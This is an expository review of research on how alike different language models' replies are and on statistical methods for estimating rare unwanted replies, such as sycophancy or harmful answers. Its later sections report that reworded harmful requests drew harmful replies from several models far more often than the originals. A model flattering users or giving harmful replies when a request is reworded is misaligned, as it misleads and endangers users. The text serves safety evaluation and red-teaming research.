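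A version of *Artificial Hivemind* dated 6 October 2026 states its claims about the clusters and the baseline more cautiously. It still describes a cluster around the river and a "secondary one" around the weaver, but says this division may oversimplify creative expression. It also lists the reliance on embeddings as a limitation. The abstract still reports a "pronounced" effect in which different models produce "strikingly similar outputs".

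### Similar ideas in different words

Embeddings can also hide real differences between models. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of replies, some of which the team had edited to vary their form. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the judges rated it 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form. Across the 90 pairs, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and 0.14 with the ratings of form, and the latter was not statistically significant. A method that matches individual sentences had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings of meaning.

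They then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with 30 replies per model to each prompt and 25 different measures. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

where D_intra is the average distance between replies from one model, D_inter the average distance between replies from two models answering the same prompt, and D_random the distance between random replies from the whole collection. N is 1 if another model's replies are as close as the model's own, and 0 if they are as far away as random text.

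| Measure | Distance within a model | Distance between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Style of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

By this account, models tend to make similar points in different words and formats. But on all 25 measures, a model's replies were more similar to each other than to other models' replies, which is further evidence against the idea that models resemble one another more than they repeat themselves.

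The value of 0.91 for embeddings has the same problem with unrelated prompts, because most random pairs of replies answer different prompts. If replies to the same prompt with different ideas had a distance of 0.25 on this embedding model (an invented figure, as nobody has measured it), using 0.25 in place of 0.895 would reduce N from 0.91 to 0.50. The two distances measured within prompts don't depend on this choice. By those distances, a model's reply is about 74% further from another model's replies than from its own other replies.

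Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Each model's own replies became more alike, with smaller distances on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Replies from different models mostly became less alike, with larger distances on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The second result seems to contradict Patel and colleagues, who reported that models converged between 2023 and 2026, but the two studies agree on embeddings, because Qiu and colleagues also found more convergence in overall meaning. The measures that moved apart included wording, fine-grained content and the ways models open and close a reply, though more varied headings and greetings are of little use to someone who wants new ideas.

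### Comparisons with people

Jiang and colleagues collected tens of thousands of human ratings of replies but no human replies to the same prompts. Without human replies, it is hard to tell whether the models' frequent comparison of time to a river is a fault. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so a model that had learned human habits accurately would also make it often.

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with people so far. Wenger and Kenett asked whether the narrowing that other researchers had seen came from using one particular model or from using language models at all. They gave three standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* reports that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. According to *Ordinary,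 Reasonable Chatbots*, this remained true after Wenger and Kenett controlled for differences in how the answers were structured, so shared chatbot formatting alone does not explain the result.

This comparison is much better evidence of excess similarity than a high cosine score, because people and models did the same tasks. The result may not hold for ordinary requests, though. People taking a creativity test are presumably trying to be original, but if asked in passing for a metaphor about time, they may well write the first one that comes to mind. NoveltyBench's human answers were closer to ordinary use, but they came from only eight people, too few to estimate how common an idea is.

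To build a matched set, researchers would give Jiang and colleagues' prompts to a large, varied group of people, with the same length limits, and collect one reply from each. The simplest comparison would be the share of replies that use the most common idea. If 90% of people also wrote about rivers, the models' replies to that prompt would closely reflect human habits. If 40% did, and the rest were divided evenly among twelve other comparisons, two people would match 19% of the time, compared with at least 85% for the original models' single metaphors. Researchers could also use the human replies to measure the embedding similarity between two different human ideas, which would settle how much of the harder baseline is shared chatbot style.

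A set of replies written by people is difficult to collect now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with three prompts and paid online workers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them. Researchers collecting a credible set would need to verify that people wrote the replies, perhaps by having them write under supervision. Even then, the set would not show whether reading models' replies makes people's own ideas more alike, which is the harm that Jiang and colleagues fear. Testing that requires an experiment on readers.

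### Why models might converge

The usual explanation for similar replies is shared training data. In heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, Wenger said that all the models learn from roughly the same material, the whole internet, and that this should make their output more uniform. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* adds that the models share an architecture and the task of predicting the next token, and that their fine-tuning methods overlap. These explanations are plausible, but none of this work varied one cause while holding the others fixed. Jiang and colleagues say a full causal analysis is beyond their scope.

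Shared training data and separate preference tuning could also combine to make models' replies more alike. Suppose two companies train base models on similar text, and each model uses a river as its metaphor 40% of the time and six other metaphors 10% each. One reply from each model would share a metaphor 22% of the time. Now suppose each company's preference tuning cubes these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, as a strong enough taste for familiar text could do. The river's share rises to 91% in both models, and their replies match 84% of the time. This requires neither copying between the companies nor raters who especially like rivers.

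Some models learn directly from others. Language models wrote the examples used to train Olmo 3 Think. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) notes that this can also happen less deliberately, when developers scrape online text that other companies' models generated. Copying would explain why so many models produce the name Elara Voss, but models with similar habits could also arrive separately at the same combination of a fashionable first name and surname. Copying must also be incomplete, because model families keep habits of their own, such as Gemma 3's frequent use of the word "plea". Jiang and colleagues warn, based on their results, that a developer who collects training examples from several models may get less variety than the number of models suggests.

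The evidence on preference tuning is mixed. Qiu and colleagues followed two post-training sequences and found that each model's distinctive conventions appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Later stages generally made replies more similar in meaning, but increased some differences in wording and format and reduced others. This fits the idea that tuning makes the content of different models' replies more similar, though two sequences are a small sample.

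Reward models could cause convergence if they gave different scores to replies that people like equally, and if different companies' reward models favoured the same ones. To test the first condition, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared the averages with scores from six reward models. The correlation was lower among replies of similar human-rated quality. Some drop is inevitable because similar replies leave less variation to predict. If human averages had a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model added independent errors of the same size, the correlation would be 0.71. Among replies whose human averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.45. The study compared reward models with people, so it doesn't directly test whether different companies' reward models favour the same replies.

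More capable models tend to repeat themselves more. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* reports a correlation of −0.59 between the variety among a single model's replies, measured as Jiang and colleagues did, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation does not establish a cause, because more capable models may also have had more post-training or may give fewer off-topic replies.

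Base models would provide a better test. If base models from different companies already favoured the same ideas, shared text would be the likely source. If they became similar only during post-training, borrowed examples and similar rewards would be more likely causes. Jiang and colleagues plan to extend their test to models without instruction tuning. To separate the effects of borrowed examples and rewards, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with the same reward and vary only who wrote the examples.

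## Estimating how often one prompt draws a rare reply

Fifty replies can show that a model nearly always compares time to a river, but they give almost no information about a reply that comes up once in 10,000 draws. Such rare replies matter when a model has many users. If people send a prompt a million times a day and one reply in a million is harmful, the model will give a harmful reply once a day on average. Per-prompt risk is the probability that a single reply to a given prompt has a stated unwanted property. The methods for estimating it also work for rare replies that a tester would welcome, such as candid criticism from a model that usually flatters.

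### Counting hits in repeated draws

The simplest method is to draw n replies to the prompt, as when measuring spread, and count the hits, meaning the replies that have the property. The estimated risk is the number of hits divided by n. If the true risk is p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives

relative error = √((1 − p) / (n × p)),

which for small p is about one over the square root of the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 hits. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, that means about a million replies.

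Often a tester gets no hits at all. If each reply has probability p of being a hit, the chance of no hits in n replies is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n (the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3). A tester who draws 1,000 replies without a hit can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on p. By the same calculation, a tester needs about 3/p replies for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

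| True risk | Replies for a 95% chance of a hit | Replies for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

In the invented essay example, a critical reply had a 1 in a trillion chance after tuning, or 1 in 11,000 if a small part of the old distribution survived. Even at 1 in 11,000, a sample of 1,000 replies would contain a critical one only 9% of the time, so it would seldom reveal the difference.

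A handful of hits still leaves a wide range. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 from 10,000 replies, which means ten hits. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. (They misprint the upper limit as 0.018%.)

For some properties, such as whether a reply contains a particular token, a tester can use the model's token probabilities instead of waiting for hits. At every step the model computes a probability for that token, whether or not the software draws it. The tester adds up these probabilities along each reply, stopping once the token has appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly the risk, so the tester can estimate the risk by averaging the sums from many replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative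 Unalignment* to measure risks as low as about one in a billion. For the rarest tokens in 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small, the relative standard error was 0.74%. Sycophancy does not depend on a single token, so testers still need a judge to read whole replies.

### Ideas that have not appeared yet

The 3/n bound applies to a property that the tester has named in advance. A tester may also want to know how much probability lies in ideas that nobody has thought to look for. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this with a simple count:

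unseen probability ≈ (number of ideas that occur exactly once) / n.

Suppose 50 replies compare time to a river 38 times, to a thief eight times, and to four other things once each. The estimate is 4/50, or about an 8% chance that the next reply will contain an idea missing from the first 50.

This works because a reply's idea is missing from the other 49 replies exactly when it occurs only once in the full set of 50. Four of the 50 replies have such ideas, so the next reply should be new about 4 times in 50. In n draws, an idea with probability pᵢ occurs exactly once with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing over ideas and dividing by n gives the expected total probability of the ideas still unseen after n − 1 draws, which is almost the same as after n.

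The estimate is rough because there are so few replies. Its standard error is about four percentage points. Labelling errors can also distort it, since each reply wrongly given its own label adds two points. The estimate doesn't show whether the 8% is made up of one idea or thousands, or whether any are harmful.

A tester can also apply the estimate to hits alone. If the tester collects 50 sycophantic replies, sorts them by how they flatter the user, and finds 20 kinds that occur once each, about 40% of the model's sycophantic replies are probably of kinds the tester has not seen.

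### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary replies can still be badly wrong about a rare property. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic reply 0.1% of the time. The judge flags 90% of sycophantic replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 replies, the expected counts are:

| | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Total |
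|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Replies the judge flags | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

The judge flags about 1.1% of replies, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of those flags are false. Drawing more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

If the tester knows both error rates, this formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

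Here it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate. But the calculation is sensitive to the false-positive rate because it subtracts two almost equal numbers. If that rate were 1.1% and the tester still used 1%, the corrected figure would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it were 0.9%, the corrected figure would be slightly negative. To keep this error below a tenth of the true rate, someone would have to check roughly a million non-sycophantic replies by hand. The judge's mistakes also increase sampling error. Even if both error rates were known exactly, reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 1.4 million replies, compared with 100,000 for a perfect judge.

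It is better for people to reread the replies that the judge flags. In the example, they would read 1,089 replies instead of 100,000 and confirm 90. Dividing 90 by 100,000 and then by the sensitivity again gives 0.1%, without having to estimate the false-positive rate. The sensitivity is still hard to measure, because that requires known sycophantic replies that resemble the ones the judge might miss. Rereading also assumes that people agree on what counts as sycophancy, and the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed often disagreed.

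### Drawing from a second model

Importance sampling needs far fewer replies because it draws them from a second model that gives hits more often. The tester then reweights the replies to recover the rate in the first model, the one under test. Write p(y) for the probability of reply y under the first model and q(y) for its probability under the second. The judge's verdict h(y) is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. After drawing k replies from the second model, Angell and colleagues calculate

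estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the reply's weight. If the second model gives a reply 500 times as often as the first, that reply counts as 1/500 of a hit.

Suppose a model flatters the user in one reply in 1,000, and the second model does so in half of its replies while keeping the flattering replies in the same proportions to one another. Every flattering reply then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of 500 draws will be flattering, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.002 / 500 = 0.001, with a relative error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 replies to be as accurate.

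The estimate is correct on average as long as the second model gives every possible hit some probability. Top-p sampling can violate this condition by removing some hits from the second model's replies entirely. Both probabilities must reflect the sampling settings in use.

### How the weights become unstable

A second model that gives hits often can still give the wrong kinds of hit. Yang and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two requirements. If H is the share of the second model's replies that are hits,

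(relative error)² = (1/k) × (1 − H + D) / H,

where D is a measure of mismatch, called a chi-square divergence, between the two models' distributions of hits. It is zero when both models give the various hits in the same proportions. The ideal second model would have H = 1 and D = 0, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build it directly, because its probabilities depend on the risk that the tester is trying to find.

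Now suppose the first model flatters in two ways, lavish praise and quiet agreement, each in one of every 2,000 replies. The second model gives lavish praise 49.9% of the time and quiet agreement only 0.1% of the time. A lavish reply therefore has a weight of about 0.001 and a quiet one 0.5. The true risk is 0.1%, but the estimate from 500 draws depends almost entirely on how many quiet replies appear.

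| Quiet replies in 500 draws | Chance | Estimated risk | Effective number of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.05% | 250 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.15% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.25% | 3.1 |

The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but most runs give an estimate of half the true risk. The overall relative error is 71%. Plain sampling with the same number of replies has only twice that error, even though the second model produces hits 500 times as often.

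The last column shows a common check on the weights, the effective sample size (Σw)² / Σw² over the hits. It is low when a few replies have most of the weight. In the example, it is high in exactly the runs that missed quiet agreement altogether. Yang and colleagues warn that a kind of hit that has not appeared cannot affect the check. The Good-Turing estimate does not help either, because it would measure the unseen probability under the second model, where quiet agreement makes up only 0.2% of the hits, compared with half under the first model.

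Longer replies make the problem worse, because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each token of a 200-token reply is 5% less likely under the second model than under the first, the weight is (1/0.95)²⁰⁰, or about 28,500.

### How Angell and colleagues choose the second model

Angell and colleagues make the second model by steering the first, which means adding a direction to its activations while it generates text. To find the direction for sycophancy, they had the model answer questions under two kinds of system prompt, one that encouraged sycophancy and one that only asked for helpfulness. A judge removed replies that were incoherent or did not follow the prompt. The direction is again the difference in average activations between the two sets of remaining replies.

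They keep the steered model close to the original in two ways. At each step they can mix the two models' token probabilities, giving the original a share α. They can also steer only the first t tokens and let the original model finish the reply. With both methods, each steered token can raise the weight by a factor of at most 1/α, and every later token leaves it unchanged. With α = 0.5 and t = 10, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

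To choose the steering strength, the layer, α and t, Angell and colleagues draw replies using many random settings, keep the hits and weight each hit by how likely it is under the original model. They then pick the setting that gives these weighted hits the highest average log-probability. Scoring another setting takes no new replies, only one pass through the model for each existing reply. They choose the setting using some of the prompts and apply it to all of them, so it may suit some prompts badly. The procedure also needs some hits to start with, and Yang and colleagues object that finding hits is the original problem when the behaviour is very rare.

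### The sycophancy test

For sycophancy, Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions from an earlier study of steering. In one, the user calls nine-to-five work schedules outdated and asks whether the model agrees. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored each reply from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence, and a reply counted as a hit if both scores were at least 50. A reply that opened by telling the user that many people shared their opinion was a hit, but one that set out arguments for and against was not.

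The team tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they drew 10,000 plain replies as a reference and compared smaller samples with it. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy than for made-up facts, which these models produced more often on a similar set of questions. Across all their tests, the team estimated that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling. On harmful requests, models that refused when asked once often gave at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws. Importance sampling generally matched the measured rates of these replies with a tenth of the draws.

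This is good evidence that the method works for moderately rare sycophancy. The evidence is weaker for the rarest cases, because the reference is a plain sample of 10,000 replies. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, such a sample would contain one sycophantic reply on average, and none 37% of the time. This makes it hard to verify the paper's claim that 500 replies are enough to estimate risks of about that size.

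Both estimates also used the same judge, so their agreement does not show that the judge was accurate. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but give no error rates for theirs. With importance sampling, a single false positive can greatly inflate the estimate. In the first example, where half of the second model's replies flatter, a real hit has a weight of 0.002 and an ordinary reply has a weight of about 2. One ordinary reply that the judge wrongly flags therefore counts as much as 1,000 real hits. A tester can guard against this by rereading the few hits with the largest weights.

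The team chose leading questions because, they say, a typical prompt has a negligible chance of drawing a sycophantic reply. Other tests found much higher rates, from 30% to 70%, but they defined sycophancy differently and used prompts designed to expose it. The results do not show how often the two models flatter people in ordinary use, and each estimate holds only for the exact wording of its question.

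In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution about steering. They drew 50 million replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 prompts, and searched them for text patterns such as profanity or Chinese characters. This gave them large sets of genuine hits to compare with those from a second model. Steering and specially written system prompts took little compute, but their hits stayed far from the genuine distribution, and using more than about 100,000 model runs hardly helped. How badly steering failed depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity, so success with one behaviour is a poor guide to success with another. Fine-tuning a second model on genuine hits matched these methods after about a million runs, but finding those hits requires the sampling that the method is meant to avoid. Xun and colleagues measured how closely the hits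 matched the genuine ones rather than the error in the estimated risk, and none of their patterns resembles sycophancy.

### Walking from reply to reply

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use no second model. They start from one reply and change it repeatedly, in a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current state. Each reply has a score, such as a rating for flattery. At each step, the program

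1. cuts the current reply at a random point and has the model write a new ending,
2. scores the new reply,
3. keeps it with probability min(1, exp(β × (new score − old score))), and otherwise returns to the old reply.

With β = 0.1, a new reply that scores five points lower than the old one has a 61% chance of being kept, and one that scores higher always is. In the long run, the chain visits each reply with a probability proportional to p(y) × exp(β × score). This is the tilt formula from preference tuning, with the score as the reward, although here nobody trains the model. (Dorman and colleagues write −λ for β.)

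The tester recovers the original distribution by dividing out the factor exp(β × score). The model's own probabilities cancel, so the method needs only the replies and their scores. Dorman and colleagues run chains at a series of tilts, from gentle to strong, and combine them with ordinary samples. Neighbouring tilts must produce overlapping sets of replies, or the program can't combine them.

They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often a 100-token continuation would be unusually hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chains reached scores whose probability was orders of magnitude too low for plain sampling to measure. Doubling the chains' length changed some tail estimates by nearly their full size, so the team claims only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude. They had no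 independent measurement of such rare scores to check the estimates against.

Many of the least readable texts were gibberish, including a story about a character whose name repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. A chain used to find extreme flattery could end up in similar nonsense unless its score also rewarded coherence, which Angell and colleagues required separately. Chains with a strong tilt also got stuck on such texts. Successive replies usually share an opening, and the program tends to reject a step that replaces the opening, because that step discards most of what made the score extreme. This would probably be a serious problem for sycophancy, since the first sentence often determines whether a reply agrees with the user.

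The method also needs a graded score. If every ordinary reply scores 0 and every sycophantic one scores 1, the score can't guide the chain until it finds a sycophantic reply by chance. A judge's rating from 0 to 100 could work, but one readability estimate used about eight million texts, counting both chains and ordinary samples. Applying a readability formula to that many texts takes very little computation, while using a judge would require running a language model on each one.

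Yang and colleagues compared this method with a rival they had developed, using texts that contain a chosen rare token. The chains gave accurate estimates for moderately rare tokens but found no hits for risks below about 1 in 100,000. The test gave the chains a small computing budget, so a longer run might have done better.

### Access and cost

| Method | What the tester needs from the model | Works with a yes-or-no property |
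|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Replies | Yes |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Replies that continue from a given opening | Only with a graded score as a guide |
| Second model made with a system prompt | Replies, and their token probabilities with and without that prompt | Yes |
| Steered second model (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Yes |
| Second model trained for the purpose (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | Yes, with a graded signal for training |

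Dorman and colleagues say that outside researchers could use their method through a standard programming interface, but this is true only if the company lets them supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. Angell and colleagues leave it to future work to build second models without access to the weights. System prompts are an obvious way to try this, but in tests by Xun and colleagues they did not reproduce the genuine distribution of hits.

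Comparisons of sample size can also leave out the computing needed for preparation. Yang and colleagues train their second model to raise the probability of hits, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. In one test, GPT-2 Small had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of using three given words in order. Their method needed 256 replies to get within a factor of ten of the true risk in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed about 29,000. With training included, their method used more than twice as much computing as plain sampling in that test, but 35 times less for a similar sequence with a risk of about 1 in 800,000. Steering requires no training of this kind, so it should start to save computing at higher risks, but the tester still has to find a direction, choose the settings and score every reply under both models.

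## Estimating rare replies across many prompts

A per-prompt risk describes one exact prompt, but a chat model receives millions of different ones. The average risk across them doesn't show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few prompts.

### Variation within and between prompts

The law of total variance separates differences among replies to one prompt from differences between prompts. With s for a reply's score and x for the prompt,

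Var(s) = E[Var(s | x)] + Var(E[s | x]).

The within-prompt variance, E[Var(s | x)], is the average variance among replies to the same prompt. The between-prompt variance, Var(E[s | x]), is the variance of the prompts' average scores. In the earlier example of praise for essays, these were 5² = 25 and 12² = 144, so 85% of the total variance came from differences between essays.

For a yes-or-no property, a reply scores 1 if it is a hit and 0 otherwise. If p is a prompt's risk, the within-prompt variance is the average of p(1 − p) across prompts, and the between-prompt variance is the variance of p across prompts. Suppose one model has a risk of 0.1% on each of 1,000 prompts, while another has a risk of 10% on ten of those prompts and none on the other 990.

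| | 0.1% on every prompt | 10% on ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Within-prompt variance | 0.000999 | 0.000900 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0 | 0.000099 |
| One reply per prompt: expected hits | 1 | 1 |
| One reply per prompt: chance of no hits | 37% | 35% |
| 20 replies per prompt: expected hits | 20 | 20 |
| 20 replies per prompt: expected prompts with two or more hits | 0.2 | 6 |

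With one reply per prompt, the two models look the same, because a reply to a randomly chosen prompt is a hit with probability equal to the average risk, however that risk is distributed. Two replies to the same prompt are both hits with probability equal to the average of p², which is the square of the average risk plus the between-prompt variance. The second model's hits keep coming from the same few prompts, so sampling each prompt repeatedly distinguishes the two models.

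A user who sends the second model one of its ten risky prompts and asks for seven replies has a 52% chance of at least one hit, compared with 0.7% for the first model. The second model's developer can also study the ten prompts and look for what they have in common.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and replies

Suppose a tester picks m prompts at random from a large collection and draws k replies to each. Write W for the within-prompt variance and B for the between-prompt variance. The average over all replies then has a variance of

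(B + W/k) / m.

If only the total number of replies, m × k, is limited, the best way to estimate the average is to sample one reply to each of as many prompts as possible, because adding replies per prompt reduces only the W term, while adding prompts reduces both terms.

Good prompts can be expensive, though, if someone has to write them or check their facts. Let each prompt cost a and each reply cost c, including judging, so the total cost is m × (a + kc). Multiplying the variance by the cost cancels m and gives

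Ba + Wc + Bkc + Wa/k.

Only the last two terms depend on k. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

k = √((a/c) × (W/B)).

If a prompt costs 100 times as much as a reply, the best number of replies is about 4 per essay in the praise example and 30 per prompt for the model with ten risky prompts. If all prompts have the same risk, B is zero, and the tester could spend the whole budget on a single prompt.

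The tester doesn't know W and B in advance but can estimate them from a small pilot with several replies per prompt. The observed hit rates vary more than the true risks, because their variance is B + W/k. With 20 replies per prompt, the evenly risky model's hit rates have a variance of 0.00005 even though its prompts all have the same risk. Subtracting an estimate of W/k from the observed variance removes this excess on average.

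The tester also needs to account for repeated replies to the same prompt when calculating the uncertainty. If the 1,000 prompts are a sample from a larger collection in which 1% of prompts have a 10% risk and the rest have none, the estimated average from 20 replies per prompt has a standard error of 0.038 percentage points. Treating the 20,000 replies as independent would understate it as 0.022 percentage points.

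To find the risky prompts, a tester can instead draw 30 replies to each prompt, then draw more replies to the prompts that produced hits. A prompt with a 10% risk has a 96% chance of producing at least one hit in the first round. The tester must estimate each prompt's risk from the second round alone, because choosing prompts for their hits inflates their first-round rates. In the evenly risky model, the first round would produce about 30 hits, nearly all from different prompts. Each of those prompts would have an observed rate of 1 in 30, over thirty times its true risk.

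### How much the wording matters

Prompts that ask for the same thing can carry very different risks of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings were not meant to trick the models into answering. The researchers estimated the risk for each version by importance sampling. Rewording often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. On one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated risk was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the riskiest rewording. On another, Phi-4's rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

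Plain sampling showed that the riskiest rewordings were much riskier than the original requests. The team drew 100 replies to the original and 100 to the riskiest rewording of each of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings, Phi-4 to 5% and 31%, and Qwen2.5-7B to 17% and 64%. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates still exaggerates the effect, and a risk of 5 in a trillion is too small to check by plain sampling.

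Some of the rewordings were also milder than the originals. In one, Grok-3 left out the user's admission that the request was a trick. Angell and colleagues report that most rewordings kept the meaning, but part of the effect may come from small changes in what the user seems to want.

They did not repeat this experiment for sycophancy. If wording matters as much there, a benchmark with one version of each question could give a poor estimate of how a model handles that question. Sampling several wordings of each question would address this, and would let the variance be split into differences between questions, between wordings of a question and between replies.

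### The worst of many prompts

For severe harms, a developer may care more about the riskiest prompt than about the average. Suppose a share q of prompts has a per-prompt risk above some threshold. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 in 1,000, this chance is 10% for 100 prompts and 63% for 1,000. A test with a few hundred prompts would therefore probably miss a kind of prompt that users will send every day.

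Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewordings. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set, measured the share above each threshold and used it to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were reliable. But because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request had versions in both sets, which made the test easier than if they had held out whole requests.

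The formula also isn't useful when no evaluation prompt exceeds the threshold. The estimated share is then zero, and so is the predicted risk for any number of prompts.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in the evaluation set. Their name for per-prompt risk is elicitation probability. The method has six steps:

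1. Draw m prompts at random from some source and measure the risk p of each.
2. Convert each risk to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, these shares run from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to the ten points.
5. Set the share to 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper has the wrong sign in front of b.)
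6. Convert the score back to a risk, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a risk of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has a risk of at least 0.1%. Between these points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the risk is about 0.6% for the top prompt in 10,000, 2% for the top prompt in 100,000 and 5% for the top prompt in a million.

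The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume, without proof, that ψ belongs to this family. They support the assumption with plots of their data and an analogy to the way training losses fall with more computing power.

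Their largest test used 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit a piece of information. Instead of generating replies to all of them, the team calculated the probability of one fixed sentence as the reply. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

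They report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would be too low half the time. But a perfect version of this method would be too low about 63% of the time, because it forecasts the level of risk that 1 prompt in n exceeds, and by the worst-of-n formula, the worst of n prompts exceeds that level about 63% of the time. The method therefore overestimates risk more than their comparison suggests, which is safer for a warning system than underestimating it.

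A smaller test used actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team drew 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a keyword for the topic. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that no risk would exceed the highest one in the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3. The risks in this test were larger, so there was less room for huge errors.

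The same fit can forecast the chance of at least one hit when each of n prompts draws one reply,

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even when no single prompt is risky.

All these forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same source as the evaluation prompts. They also depend on only ten points, so a rarer and riskier kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation set has no effect on the line. Measurement errors matter more than usual, since the ten highest observed rates tend to include some that are high by chance. To reduce sampling, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten. They did not test forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, and none of their tests concerned sycophancy.

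### Rare outputs over random inputs

In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how to estimate the probability that an input from a formally specified distribution makes a language model produce a particular output, when that probability is too small for plain sampling. They note that researchers in computer vision had considered the question before. Wu and Hilton's setup allows exact checks. The inputs were strings of tokens, each drawn independently from a stated list, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The model always gave its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

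Such inputs look nothing like conversations, but the experimenter knows the probability of each one. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each of three very small models to find the true probabilities of output tokens. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and limited each method to only 65,536 model calls.

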